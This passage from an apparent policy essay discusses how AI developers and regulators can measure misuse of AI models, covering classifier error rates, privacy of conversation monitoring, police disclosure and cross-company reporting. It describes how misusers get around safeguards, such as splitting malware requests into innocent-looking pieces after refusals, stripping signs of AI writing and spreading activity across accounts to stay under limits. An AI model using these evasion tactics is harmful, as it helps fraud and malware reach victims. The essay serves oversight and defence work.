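A drug company mostly receives cases that a doctor or patient chose to report, whereas an AI developer looking for misuse searches everyone's conversations. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. If 100 of a million users were misusers, it would flag 60 of them and about 1,000 innocent people. Reviewers would look through about 17 innocent people's conversations for each misuser they found.

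Ansari considers this kind of monitoring legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unclear how much monitoring privacy laws permit, and the answer varies between countries.

Developers can reduce the intrusion with systems such as Anthropic's Clio, which Dai and colleagues describe. Clio groups similar conversations and has Claude label each group. Staff can read the labels to learn what people use the model for, including unexpected uses. This would help with the exposure section of a misuse report, but it would be less useful for finding rare misuse. One person planning a poisoning would not form a group, and a scammer's translations could end up among thousands of ordinary ones.

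*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* recommends classifying only the model's replies, and testing classifiers on artificial or outside data so that staff do not routinely read real conversations. Replies may be enough to detect malware, because the code can reveal its purpose. They are less useful when the reply is a polite message from a bank's fraud department, because whether it is misuse depends on whether the user works for the bank. Developers who test their classifiers only on such data also cannot be sure that the results hold for real users.

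A regulator could also inspect data inside a secure computing environment that releases totals but not conversations. Ansari notes that parts of this technology exist, but no law yet sets out how a regulator could require it in a form that protects privacy.

Users may worry most about what happens after a reviewer reads something alarming. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compares how major US companies decide whether to contact the police. OpenAI made its criteria more flexible after it failed to warn police about ChatGPT use by the person responsible for the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Its chief executive apologised in April 2026. In the autumn, police arrested a Claude user in Florida after automated monitoring and human review led to a report to law enforcement.

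Census agencies can promise never to pass personal answers to the police, which encourages people to answer honestly. A developer cannot sensibly make the same promise about a sample of conversations, because a reviewer might find a credible plan to kill someone. It could instead promise to report only imminent threats to life and to use everything else only for statistics. A reviewer who found a small fraud would then count it without reporting the person. Some victims would find that hard to accept, but a broader rule would turn a statistical exercise into a search of randomly chosen people for crimes.

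Legislators will have to choose how much privacy to give up for a better estimate. Whatever they choose, the report should state how many conversations human reviewers read and how much reviewing only that many widened the range of uncertainty.

### Misusers adapt

Unlike bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic, people who misuse AI can adapt by reading a developer's reports, news coverage and one another's advice. For example, OpenAI saw scammers removing signs of AI writing, including long dashes, which people had been discussing online for months.

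Misusers also learn from refusals. In another of OpenAI's cases, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests. The developer then asked for separate pieces of code, such as a tool that monitors what a user copies and pastes. Each piece could have had an innocent use, and the developer probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. If OpenAI had counted only explicit requests for malware, its count might have fallen as users like this one became more careful.

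OpenAI responds by looking for patterns across a user's activity instead of judging one request at a time. Someone who asks for a clipboard monitor, a tool to extract saved passwords and a way to hide both from antivirus software is much more suspicious than someone who asks for only one of them.

Developers could also run a separate classifier only to measure misuse. They would not use it to refuse requests or ban accounts, so misusers would get no clues about what triggers it. If the enforcement classifier detected 50% less fraud than before and the hidden one detected no change, scammers would probably have learned to evade the enforcement classifier. The developer would still have to act on any serious danger the hidden classifier detected, and each action would risk revealing how that classifier works.

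Some safeguards can't be secret, because honest customers need to know the rules. Scammers in the fraud example could stay under the 100-message limit by opening ten accounts and generating 99 messages a day on each. The developer could check for this by comparing the number of accounts just below the limit before and after the rule began. A sudden increase in accounts generating 95 to 100 messages a day would be a good reason to investigate.

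A fall in detected misuse is therefore much weaker evidence of success than a fall in side effects. It is most convincing when a separate measure of harm to victims also falls and the decline in detected misuse lasts long enough for misusers to have tried several ways around the safeguard.

### Misuse spreads across companies and private copies

One company often sees only a small part of an operation. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that the Stop News operators tried to make their videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI could not confirm which models they eventually used.

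OpenAI was able to link an operation it had disrupted in 2024 to one that Anthropic exposed in 2025 because Anthropic had published enough detail. A regulator could make such connections faster if every developer sent it information on serious cases. Ansari describes a model in finance, where national units that investigate suspicious payments cooperate across borders. Developers could submit phone numbers and payment details in a scrambled form that lets the regulator find matches without circulating people's names. Scammers could still avoid a match by using new phone numbers and cards.

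Marketplaces such as OpenRouter should contribute too, because their customers can switch from one company's model to another's by changing a single line of text. Each developer might see a short burst of suspicious requests, while the marketplace could see one customer moving between five models.

These reporting measures do not cover private copies of downloadable models. Ansari notes that no shared system exists for monitoring those copies. Regulators therefore cannot require data on their misuse, because nobody has it.

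OpenAI's case from February 2026 suggests how much misuse could go unseen when people run models privately. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against government critics with at least 300 staff in one province, and claimed that teams there had experimented with downloadable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI could not verify that claim. It learned these details only from status reports the user edited with its model. If the user had edited them with a private model instead, OpenAI might have seen little more than the request it refused.

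Private copies of a model also make it harder to tell whether a safeguard has worked. Suppose scammers generate 1,000 fraudulent messages a day with a company's hosted model. The company adds an identity check and the number falls to 600, but the scammers produce the other 400 with private copies. The company can truthfully report a 40% reduction, even though the public receives as many fraudulent messages as before.

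The regulator's best check is a measure of harm that does not depend on knowing which tool the criminal used. Banks could report how many customers lost money to someone impersonating the bank. If that number kept rising while every developer reported less fraud, scammers might have moved to private copies of models, found ways to evade the classifiers, or gone back to writing the messages themselves. The regulator could conclude from the bank figures that the safeguards had not solved the problem, but could not determine which of these changes had occurred.
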